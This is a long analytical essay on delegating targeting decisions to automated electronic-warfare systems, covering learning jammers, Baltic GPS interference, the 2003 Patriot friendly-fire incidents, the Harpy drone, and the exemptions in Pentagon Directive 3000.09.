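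A smaller device, D-JACK, automatically detects enemy drone controllers that use the ELRS radio protocol and aims its jamming at them, according to its maker's description as reported in Euromaidan Press' *Mini air defense against FPVs and the “Peace Duck” AI interceptor*. A protocol identifies a type of equipment but not its owner, so a system like this needs other evidence to tell a Russian controller from a Ukrainian one.

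Both products seem closer to a fast threat library than to BLADE, since they search for known kinds of drone link. In Ukraine, then, software in service apparently selects some signals to jam, but the ability to devise a response to an unknown signal is still mostly in testing.

### The case for letting the jammer decide

Speed is a stronger argument for delegation in jamming than in computer networks. A missile that flies at 1,000 metres a second covers 40 km in 40 seconds. If analysts needed three hours to update the threat library, they would finish long after the missile arrived. There are also too many signals for people to process. Courtat and colleagues write that a receiver in a crowded area may have to process tens of millions of radar pulses a second.

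Still, the jammer decides both which emitter to attack and how to attack it, and these decisions don't need the same speed. A pilot can't invent a jamming response in 40 seconds, let alone change it each time the radar changes its signal. But 40 seconds may be long enough to look at a display and approve jamming against one unknown radar. Software would then choose the technique, and a person would stay involved in choosing the target. This wouldn't work if twenty radars appeared together, or if the jammer were on a drone that had lost contact with its operator.

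The second argument is that jamming the wrong signal does little harm. Jamming is usually non-lethal, and its direct effect ends when the transmission stops, which may be after only a few seconds. Failing to jam the right radar, however, may get a crew killed. US policy on autonomous weapons is more lenient toward jamming equipment than toward lethal force.

Let p be the chance that an unknown emitter is about to guide a missile at an aircraft, L the loss if it is and the aircraft doesn't jam it, and B the harm jamming does to bystanders. If jamming always works, it is worthwhile when p × L is greater than B. If L is 1,000 times B, the aircraft should jam any emitter with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, even though 999 of every 1,000 emitters at that threshold would be harmless.

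That policy can be sensible for one aircraft in danger, but only if B is small. If the harm to bystanders is 100 times greater than the designers assumed, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 10%, and a jammer still set to 0.1% will transmit far too often.

Haigh favours systems that work at the pace of the mission "with minimal human supervision", arguing that a plan fixed beforehand will soon fail. "I don't want my EW system to be an idiot," Haigh told JED, meaning one that repeats an action after it has failed. Haigh also advises developers to move in small steps, since some systems only need to analyse the signals around them better and don't have to learn from their mistakes.

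Courtat and colleagues at Thales, which sells electronic warfare equipment, put more emphasis on limits. They argue that AI assistance must stay under human control, with "clearly defined and validated areas of use". They don't ask for a person to approve every transmission. They see no need to add people to processing close to the raw signal, where people were never involved, and they want AI to optimise jamming in real time. But they want operators to check, before the next mission, any new type of signal that the AI has found.

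The two positions are closer than their wording suggests, because both leave the fastest decisions to machines. The harder disagreement is over whether a jammer may attack a type of signal that it learned to recognise ten minutes ago and no operator has yet confirmed. Haigh's argument about rare and lethal modes supports allowing this, at least when the aircraft itself is in danger. Thales's rule is a reason not to allow it, although the company foresees some retraining during missions.

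### Everyone else on the band

A jammer may select one emitter, but its energy reaches every receiver within range that is tuned to the same band. In free space, a jammer with power P and an antenna that radiates equally in all directions produces a signal of strength P / (4πr²) at distance r. If a certain kind of receiver stops working once this strength passes a fixed level, the maximum distance at which the jammer can disable it grows with the square root of P.

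If the jammer disrupts these receivers out to 10 km, four times the power will disrupt them out to 20 km. The affected area on the ground grows in proportion to the power, from about 314 to 1,257 square km. With one receiver in every square km, about 940 more would stop working.

Directing the beam reduces the number of bystanders affected only if the operator also lowers the power. If the jammer concentrates the same power into a twelfth of the circle, the signal there is twelve times stronger and reaches about 3.5 times as far, so the wedge it covers has the same area as the original circle. At a twelfth of the power, the beam would reach the original 10 km and cover 26 square km.

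A jammer's actual reach varies with terrain and the receiver's altitude, and a receiver close to its own transmitter is harder to jam. Radio waves of this kind travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth shields receivers near the ground. An airliner at 10,000 metres has a line of sight to a jammer about 350 km away, but when it descends to 100 metres, shortly before landing, that distance falls to about 36 km.

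Learning software may worsen interference with bystanders, because most of them transmit nothing. A satellite navigation receiver, for example, only receives signals, so a jammer can't detect it or observe that it has failed. Suppose one response stops a hostile radar 90% of the time and disrupts bystanders up to 10 km away, while another stops it 95% of the time and disrupts them up to 20 km away. Software that scores only the effect on the radar will learn to choose the second, which quadruples the affected area for a gain of five percentage points. The designers would have to add a penalty for power or reach, and decide in advance how to weigh harm to bystanders against the effect on the radar.

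### Flights and ships around the Baltic

The best evidence of harm to bystanders comes from the Baltic region, where Russian jamming of satellite navigation has become routine. Governments in the region reported to the UN's aviation agency that it affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace* reports that an average of 27.4% of flights in the region experienced interference that April. According to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026), Latvia counted 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025. Latvia recorded 379 between January and April 2026, 5% fewer than in the same months of 2025.

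The interference had little effect on most flights because aircraft have other ways to navigate. Latvian and Estonian officials say flying remains safe. But Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu in Estonia in 2024 after pilots twice abandoned a landing. In November 2026, interference disrupted a Finnair approach to Kuopio in Finland. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, reports that the aircraft climbed away, approached from a different direction and still landed on time.

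A Lithuanian security official told The Times that ships have fewer alternatives to GPS than aircraft do, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Królewiec zgłusza sygnał GPS na wschodnim Bałtyku. Konsekwencje dla żeglugi*, which summarises the newspaper's investigation. Estonia has recorded at least 60 cases of interference with ships in its waters since the start of 2024. Several German warships briefly lost satellite navigation during an exercise in the Gulf of Gdańsk.

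Two cases from the Baltic Sea weaken the claim that jamming is brief. Researchers from Gdynia Maritime University and GPS Patron recorded jamming in the Gulf of Gdańsk that lasted up to 20 hours at a time. The Finnish coast guard reports almost continuous interference in the eastern Gulf of Finland. Receivers recover when the jamming stops, but a pilot or captain can't count on that happening before the next landing or narrow channel.

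Some of this jamming is probably defensive. ERR News' *Flight safety in Estonia not compromised by Russian GPS disruptions* reports that interference rose again after Ukrainian drones repeatedly hit Russian ports on the Baltic, including Ust-Luga. If Russia was trying to keep drones from finding its ports, the disruption to airliners over Finland was a side effect of its defence against Ukraine.

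None of these accounts attributes the interference to a machine that selected its own targets. GPS jamming doesn't require one, because navigation satellites transmit on published frequencies and a crew can switch on a powerful jammer and leave it running. The Baltic figures therefore show what jamming can do to bystanders, but not how often a self-directed jammer would choose the wrong signal.

One argument for delegation is that a system that jams only when it detects a hostile drone could do much less harm than one that transmits 20 hours a day. If 30 drones came within range in a day and each required two minutes of jamming, the system would transmit for one hour. Software can manage such precise switching more easily than a tired crew can. This advantage disappears if the software raises many false alarms, or if the drones navigate by satellite and emit nothing for it to detect.

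### Testing a jammer that keeps learning

Engineers can test a conventional jammer by playing it each signal in its library and checking the response. If it passes, it should behave the same way in combat. This doesn't work for a jammer that learns in use, because its software changes during missions, after the engineers have approved it. Identical jammers on two aircraft could differ by the time they land.

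The order of events can also affect what a jammer learns. If there are 50 kinds of signal and a mission includes ten encounters, there are 50¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 98 quadrillion. ARC's thousands of simulator tests would cover a tiny fraction of them. Many sequences will lead to much the same behaviour, but it is hard to predict which ones won't.

A long run of successful tests can overstate a learning jammer's reliability. If a system makes no errors in 3,000 random tests, a common statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. The rule assumes that the tests resemble real missions and that the system doesn't change. But a learning jammer is designed to change, and an opponent can make real missions differ from the tests by keeping some radar modes hidden until a war, as the Russians may have done with the SA-20.

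Haigh therefore argues that testers should examine the learning process and not just the model it has produced so far. They would measure how quickly the system learns, how much data it needs, how well it handles unexpected situations and whether it can estimate its own confidence. Designers can also limit which parts of the system learn during a mission. In one method Haigh describes, engineers train a large neural network beforehand and freeze all but a small final part, which can still learn in flight. This makes the system easier to check, but a sound learning process can still produce a wrong result from a misleading event.

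Courtat and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's performance and the confidence of its predictions during operations, since conditions may drift from those in training. They also suggest running older processing methods alongside the AI and merging the results. ARC's designers wanted the system to store what it had learned, which would help investigators work out afterwards why it had jammed a particular signal.

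Fixed limits are the easiest part to test. Engineers could bar a jammer from certain frequencies, cap its power and stop each transmission after a set time, regardless of the learning software's output. Cutting its power to a quarter would halve its reach in free space. A ban on jamming satellite navigation frequencies would protect airliners from the kind of interference seen around the Baltic, but it would not protect bystanders whose equipment shares a band with a hostile radar.

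Thales also has a tool for identifying communications that labels an unfamiliar signal "unknown" instead of forcing it into a known category, and lets the operator decide what it is. A jammer that waited for that decision would avoid disrupting many bystanders. But a crew facing an incoming missile can't always wait, and may prefer to risk jamming an unknown signal. That risk is easier to accept with a jammer, which the crew can switch off, than with a missile that homes in on the same signal.

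## Weapons that home on a radar signal: the Patriot incidents of 2003

An anti-radiation missile uses a receiver to measure the direction of a radar's transmissions and follows them to the antenna. Air forces fire these missiles at the radars that guide surface-to-air missiles, so that other aircraft can get past. In March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American air-defence battery mistook a British aircraft for an anti-radiation missile and shot it down. Less than two days later, an American pilot mistakenly fired an anti-radiation missile at an American battery.

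### The Tornado

Both batteries belonged to the Patriot system, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. A Patriot battery consists of a radar, launchers and a control station with a small crew. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the battery's computers calculate the altitude, speed and trajectory of each object in the air, use them to classify it, and display the classification as an icon on the crew's screen. The battery can also query an aircraft by radio using identification friend or foe (IFF), and a friendly aircraft replies automatically with a code.

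At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The battery queried the object by IFF and got no reply. The crew launched a missile, which killed both men in the Tornado, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

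The software classified the Tornado, but the Patriot crew decided to fire at it. Patriot has two modes, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The ministry's report doesn't name the mode in use that night, but it says the crew had to decide whether to engage and launched the missile. The ministry also found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, which let the battery defend itself against anti-radiation missiles.

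The Patriot software identified anti-radiation missiles by their pattern of flight and the lack of an IFF reply, a criterion that an aircraft with failed IFF equipment would also meet. The flight criteria covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile in service around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent fitted them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

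The Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power. Ground crew had tested it before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but certain power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the settings for it. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a complete loss of power would also have prevented the aircraft from sending the second code.

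The ministry's report also lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that a computer was in charge. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace, in which the Tornado was one of a pair flying home at the published speed and height. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that the other Tornado's IFF was working. The inquiry thought a crew with the wider picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

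Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about a minute. Hawley (2007), an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who studied the incidents at an Army general's request, gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The Cove says the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after it was classified. These figures may measure different parts of the sequence, but none of the sources reconciles them. The crew could perhaps have radioed the neighbouring battery in a minute, but not in ten seconds.

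Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The inquiry concluded that its flight path would soon have changed enough for the software to reclassify it. But if the missile had been real, it could have destroyed the radar and perhaps killed the crew while they waited. In principle, the crew could also have switched the radar off to deprive the missile of the signal it homes on. That would have left the troops they were protecting without cover against ballistic missiles, and some anti-radiation missiles can still fly to a radar's last known position.

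### The F-16

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 heading for a mission near Baghdad. The pilot fired a HARM, the standard American anti-radiation missile. Nobody was hurt, but the missile damaged the battery's radar, as Dewitte (2003) reported the next day in *U.S. F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery in friendly fire incident*.

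The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* says the Patriot battery was preparing to fire, but the pilot fired first. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the newspaper that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking the aircraft but may have thought the radar was Iraqi. He thought the pilot did the right thing.

The pilot chose to fire at that radar, and the missile then homed in on it. By the Pentagon's definitions, the missile is a semi-autonomous weapon because a person selected the target. The signal showed the pilot that a radar was tracking the aircraft closely, as a radar does before a launch, but not whose radar it was. None of these accounts explains whether the F-16's warning equipment identified the radar as a Patriot.

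It is less certain that anyone in the battery decided to track the F-16. Coyle expected investigators to look closely at Patriot's automated mode, in which the radar may lock on to a target without operator action. If that happened here, the system's mistake about the F-16 led the pilot to mistake the battery for a threat. The pilot and the battery were both on the defensive, and each had good reason to think the other was about to fire.

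### A missile that did not exist

In another fatal mistake on 2 April, Patriot units shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. It is harder to say who chose the target in this case than in the other two.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to ready. The system then falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired.

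The interceptor switched on its own seeker near its predicted meeting point with the ballistic missile. The seeker detected the F/A-18 there instead of a missile. MIT Technology Review reports that two interceptors hit the aircraft.

The officer gave an order without meaning to fire, the system selected a target that didn't exist, and the interceptor homed on an aircraft that nobody had considered. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer, arguing that there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and doubted that the launch crew knew at the time what they had hit. The standby procedure had added a human step, but it did not require anyone to decide whether to shoot.

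### Two out of eleven

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the invasion. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, all successful by the Army's count, and two were against friendly aircraft, the Tornado and the F/A-18. The Army Research Laboratory's report gives Patriot's friendly-fire rate as 18% of engagements.

With so few events, one more or one fewer changes the rate a lot. Without the F/A-18 loss, the rate would have been one in ten, or 10%, and with a third loss it would have been three in 12, or 25%. A standard 95% confidence interval for two in 11 runs from about 2% to 52%. Even this interval assumes that the engagements were independent and took place under the same conditions, but commanders changed the procedures after the first loss.

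Coalition aircraft made thousands of flights during the invasion, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, so the risk to a pilot on each flight was small, far below 18%. For a crew about to fire, it was more useful to know how often this particular kind of alarm was true.

Patriot crews probably almost never faced a real anti-radiation missile attack. These missiles usually come from aircraft, and according to the Los Angeles Times, no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. If there are no real attacks, every alarm is false, however accurate the detector. This is the most extreme form of the base-rate problem in the MonsterMind example. On the third night of the war, the crew couldn't be sure that an alarm was false, because the coalition did not know whether Iraq might still send up aircraft. But the coalition could have required stronger evidence for a threat it had little reason to expect.

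### Approval that adds little judgement

On 23 March, a Patriot crew with a minute or less to decide relied on an aircraft's flight pattern and missing radio reply to identify it. Hawley's explanation for this starts several decades earlier.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There were no friendly aircraft at that height, and in a nuclear war commanders would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where objects are easier to confuse. Early studies that Hawley worked on found the automatic mode too unreliable against aircraft, and the Army at first told units not to use it.

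The Army changed its mind because of the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched Patriot to automatic, and it seemed to do very well. The Army said it had intercepted 45 of the 47 Iraqi Scud missiles it targeted. It later reduced the claim to 24 warheads, and a congressional study found good evidence for four at most. Even so, according to Hawley, the apparent success led the Army to trust the system too much and to reduce its crews' training and experience.

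Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects, but Hawley found that operators weren't taught this in training. The Army's inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills", and the British inquiry noted that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had little practice recognising false alarms. Psychologists call the result automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its record justifies.

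Long, uneventful shifts made this worse. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. The Pentagon had long required "positive human control" of such systems, but in Hawley's experience this could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

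A person who approves a machine's decisions can correct its mistakes only if they have other information or a reason to doubt what is on the screen. Suppose the software wrongly classifies ten friendly aircraft as missiles. A crew that rejects half of those classifications saves five aircraft, but a crew that sees only the software's conclusion, and has learned to trust it, may save none. The crew that shot down the Tornado approved the launch without catching the software's mistake.

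Operators need grounds to doubt a machine's warning, as a Soviet case shows. *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, recounts how the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported an American missile launch just after midnight on 26 September 1983. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not the handful on the display, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch. The Patriot crew had no second sensor to consult and little training in recognizing false alarms.

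The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also examined the Patriot incidents. It found that the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that operators learned to trust the software, according to MIT Technology Review. The board wanted operators to have more control. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise". Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. A member of the Army's investigating team later said the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

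### The case for keeping the automatic mode

None of these critics wanted to abolish Patriot. The Defense Science Board called it a "substantial success" in 2003, and its design made sense for a heavy missile attack. Trusting the machine too little can also get people killed. Hawley agrees that operators who insist on checking each missile could be overwhelmed when many ballistic missiles arrive together.

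A rule that depends on the type of target relies on the same classification whose errors it is supposed to guard against. For example, one compromise would let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles and require approval for anything that might be an aircraft. This would not have helped with the F/A-18, because the software had reported a ballistic missile. It would have helped with the Tornado only if the rule treated anti-radiation missiles as possible aircraft.

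After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request permission, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. There were no further accidents, but by luck Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested in a real attack.

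Later changes were less drastic. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. This removes the ambiguity that led to the death of the F/A-18's pilot, because an order to get ready no longer causes the system to fire. The Army also began to teach crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

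Some British remedies aimed to improve information about the aircraft rather than change how operators approved a launch. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. With either measure, the crew could have learned of their IFF fault before they came within range of a Patriot, without slowing anyone in the control station.

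On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. Some early commentators blamed a Patriot and speculated about artificial intelligence, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who suspected a Kuwaiti fighter. No published finding identifies automation as a factor, so the accident doesn't yet add to the evidence above.

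### The Harpy

In 2003 a person was at least at the controls when each weapon fired, but the Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, attacks without one. It is a small propeller-driven drone with a warhead, which a crew launches from a canister on a truck. It flies to an area and circles there for hours, searching for radar signals. When it detects a signal that matches one on its stored list, it dives into the source and explodes. If the radar switches off in time, the Harpy can break off the attack and resume searching.

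The Harpy's operator chooses the area, the launch time and the kinds of radar to attack, and the weapon then chooses which radar to hit and when. The operator may not know whether there is a radar in the area, let alone where it is or what is beside it. Under the Pentagon's distinction, the operator has approved a general class of target and the Harpy selects the individual one. By contrast, a pilot who fires a HARM at a radar that is tracking the aircraft has already selected the individual target.

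Both weapons home on a signal in the same basic way, so they differ mainly in how long and how widely they may search. Suppose that in a square 20 km on each side, a radar of the type the weapon seeks, but which the operator did not mean to hit, switches on once every 20 hours on average. The chance that at least one such radar appears during a search of t hours is 1 − e^(−t/20). This would be about 0.25% for a missile that could strike anything in the square but stayed in the air for only three minutes, and about 9.5% for a drone that searches for two hours.

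Doubling the sides of the square to 40 km quadruples the area. If such radars are equally common throughout it, the drone's figure rises to about 33%. The chance of hitting one is lower, because the Harpy may find its intended target first. An operator can reduce the risk considerably without approving the final dive, by choosing a smaller area or a shorter search.

Supporters can point out that a missile-guidance radar suits machine targeting much better than a computer on the internet does. Its signal is distinctive, few civilians own anything like it, and the transmitting equipment is what the attacker wants to destroy. There is no close equivalent to a cyberattack routed through a relay. Radar crews also transmit briefly to avoid being hit, so a person who had to approve each strike might often be too late. If the threat of a Harpy persuades a crew to keep its radar off, aircraft can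 pass safely without anyone being killed.

These arguments are strongest when only one side has radars of the listed type. Opposing armies often use the same models, as Russia and Ukraine do with Soviet-designed air defences, so identifying a radar's model from its signal doesn't show which army is using it. Forces can also move during a search of several hours, so a friendly radar may enter an area that had none at launch. An opponent could also place a transmitter that imitates a missile radar next to a building it wants the other side to hit. The Harpy's receiver would register a valid target in all three cases.

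A Harpy strike is also less clearly defensive than the F-16 pilot's shot. The pilot fired at a radar that seemed to be preparing an attack, whereas a Harpy can hit a radar that has threatened no one and has just been switched on to see what is in the sky. The strike may protect aircraft that will fly through later, but the radar's crew may be defending a city from them.

Israel Aerospace Industries later developed the Harop, a related drone with a camera and a link to an operator, who can approve a strike or call it off. The link can fail or be jammed, and an operator with a few seconds of video may defer to the machine as readily as the Patriot crews did. If both armies use the same type of radar, the video may not show which army a radar belongs to either. But it may show a bus parked beside the radar, which the Harpy's receiver cannot detect.

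## The Pentagon's autonomous weapons rule and its exemptions for cyber and jamming

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Under the directive, three senior officials would have to approve a weapon like the Harpy before the US armed forces developed it, and three would have to approve it again before it entered service. A jammer that chose its own targets could be developed and fielded without those approvals. The directive does not apply at all to software that disables foreign computers.

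### Reviews instead of bans

The directive aims to make unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. According to FAS, an American research organisation, the 2012 version lists human error, faulty code, lost communications and enemy cyberattacks among the possible causes of such engagements.

The directive does not require a person to approve each engagement, though many people believe it does. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said in February 2021 that it did. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". A Pentagon official later repeated the misreading in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, citing the directive as evidence that an operator "has always been in the loop".

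Both versions require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For a supervised weapon, that judgement may consist of deciding when to switch it on. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon policy official, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

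The restraint therefore comes from testing and review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires realistic tests of every weapon it covers against opponents who adapt. If a weapon can't finish an engagement within the time and area its operators intended, it must stop or request further input from them. Operators also need clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

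Some autonomous weapons also need the senior review, once before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. An approved weapon needs a new review if engineers later make substantial changes to its algorithms or intended targets.

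Horowitz said that the directive does not cover early research, including laboratory work, pre-prototypes and field experiments. DARPA's jamming programmes, BLADE and ARC, probably counted as early research, at least until the armed forces began turning them into equipment.

The table compares the 2023 version with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). "Kinetic" force is physical force, such as an explosion or a collision.

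| System | 2012 | 2023 | Must its use be defensive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software for cyberspace operations | Outside the directive | Outside the directive | No |
| Autonomous systems using non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No senior review | No senior review | No |
| Supervised autonomous systems protecting bases and crewed vehicles | No senior review, if they do not select people as targets | No senior review, if they select only equipment | Yes |
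| Supervised autonomous systems protecting deployed uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | No senior review, if they select only equipment | Yes |
| Semi-autonomous weapons | No senior review | No senior review | No |
| Other autonomous weapons | Senior review | Senior review | No |

### Why cyber is left out

Neither version gives a reason for leaving out cyberspace. A plausible one is that cyber operations already have their own chain of approval. The NSA staff who ran TUTELAGE had to ask US Cyber Command for permission just to block two internet domains. But a chain of approval doesn't determine how thoroughly anyone must test software that will select targets by itself, only who may authorise an operation. The Pentagon may have secret rules for such testing.

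Even if the directive stopped excluding cyber capabilities, some could still avoid the senior review. Suppose the directive had covered them and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had built MonsterMind. The system would have selected computers, which are equipment, and acted on them without physical force. Unless its effects counted as lethal, it would have qualified for the same exemption as a jammer and avoided the review.

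It would still have had to meet the general requirements, some of which address the weaknesses of automatic hack-back. The 2023 version requires that weapons containing AI withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing". A counterattack program that trusted the apparent source of traffic would fail this requirement. The limit on area would also be hard to meet, since an internet address shows only roughly where a computer is.

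### Why jammers skip the senior review

The 2012 version gave "some forms of electronic attack" as its example of non-lethal, non-kinetic force. The word "some" was necessary because electronic attack also includes missiles that home in on radars. The 2023 version drops the example but keeps the category. Both versions refer to the Pentagon's separate policy on non-lethal weapons. The reasoning is evidently that a mistake with such a weapon does less harm than a mistake with a missile.

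This exemption has very few conditions. It can apply even if no operator supervises the system, no attack is under way, and the system isn't protecting anything. A jammer that blinds radars ahead of a bombing raid qualifies as easily as one that protects a fighter from a missile.

"Non-lethal" also describes only the force the system applies, not all of its consequences. A jammer aimed at a drone's navigation uses non-lethal force against equipment even if an airliner on the same frequencies has to abandon a landing.

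The directive's testing rules are a poor fit for jammers that learn. After a weapon's initial operational tests, the 2012 version requires further tests of each "new or revised operating state". Engineers can test a new threat library this way, but not a response that a jammer works out in flight. The directive doesn't say whether a learned response counts as a new state. If it does, the requirement would rule out most learning during missions. Otherwise, the tests would miss the part of the system most likely to behave unexpectedly.

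### Why supervised defences skip it

The exemption for bases and crewed vehicles applies to "time-critical or saturation attacks", which arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot or in numbers no crew could handle. The system must have a supervisor and must be defending a place or vehicle with people in it, so a delay could kill people. Patriot fits this description well.

Patriot also shows the weakness of the limit on targets. A crewed aircraft is equipment, at least on an ordinary reading, so a system that selects the aircraft has not selected the people inside it. Patriot units killed three airmen in two incidents in 2003, and both engagements would have been within that limit.

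The 2023 version widened the exemption. The defending weapon no longer has to be at the base or on the vehicle it protects, as long as a network connects them. A new exemption covers the defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. The argument about saving lives is weaker here because nobody is on board, although losing a drone can expose the troops who depend on it. The new provision also omits the references to "local defense" and to an attempted attack. Horowitz described the revisions as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", which is fair for much of the text but understates this change.

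Outsiders cannot easily check how the Pentagon applies any of these exemptions. The 2023 version requires acquisition officials to document that a weapon is exempt before development and again before fielding, and a working group advises developers who are unsure. But a spokesperson said the department cannot comment on the review process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). There is no public count of the systems that have gone through senior review or avoided it.

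A weapon exempt from the senior review still needs ordinary safety and legal reviews, which are the main checks left on an exempt jammer. These reviews are getting faster for some of the equipment most likely to be exempt. On 28 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed a memo to speed up the delivery of counter-drone systems, many of which rely on jamming. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Drones do kill soldiers while systems await review, and the memo doesn't change the rules for operating these systems.

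### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. However, Pentagon rules already meant that the 2012 version would expire after ten years unless renewed.

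No new version of the rule seems to have become public by early December 2026, but one may exist. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and NDTV reports that the only public edition dates from 2018. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days, which might cover cyber operations or electronic attack. For now, the 2023 version is the best public guide to the rules.

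NSPM-11 doesn't mention the cyber exclusion or the exemption for jamming, so the Pentagon could keep, narrow or widen either. The memorandum generally favors faster adoption of AI. It requires that AI systems be "controllable", but defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Software could meet that definition without anyone approving its individual actions. Operators can correct a jammer by switching it off, but it may be too late for corrective action once a program has wiped a foreign server.

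The revised targeting doctrine goes further in one respect, suggesting that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions but doesn't provide them.

### Four tests for "defensive"

The directive's leniency toward supervised weapons rests partly on the idea that defence is less dangerous than attack. Its wording distinguishes the two by several criteria, which often conflict. "Local defense" refers to a purpose and a place, an "attempted" attack to a moment in time, and "non-lethal, non-kinetic" to a kind of effect.

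Suppose a server abroad is sending an attack to a ministry's network. The ministry's software crashes the server, and the attack stops.

The action is defensive if judged by its purpose, because the ministry wanted only to protect its network. But purpose is hard to verify from outside, since a saboteur could crash the same server with the same code. It is also easy to claim too broadly. The ministry could have claimed the same purpose if it had crashed the server a week earlier, after a tip that somebody planned to use it.

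The action's timing also makes it defensive, because the attack came first and was still going on. The same action an hour after the last hostile packet would look like punishment. Many attacks come in bursts, and tracing takes time, so the software may be ready to respond during a pause. It would then have to predict whether another burst was coming.

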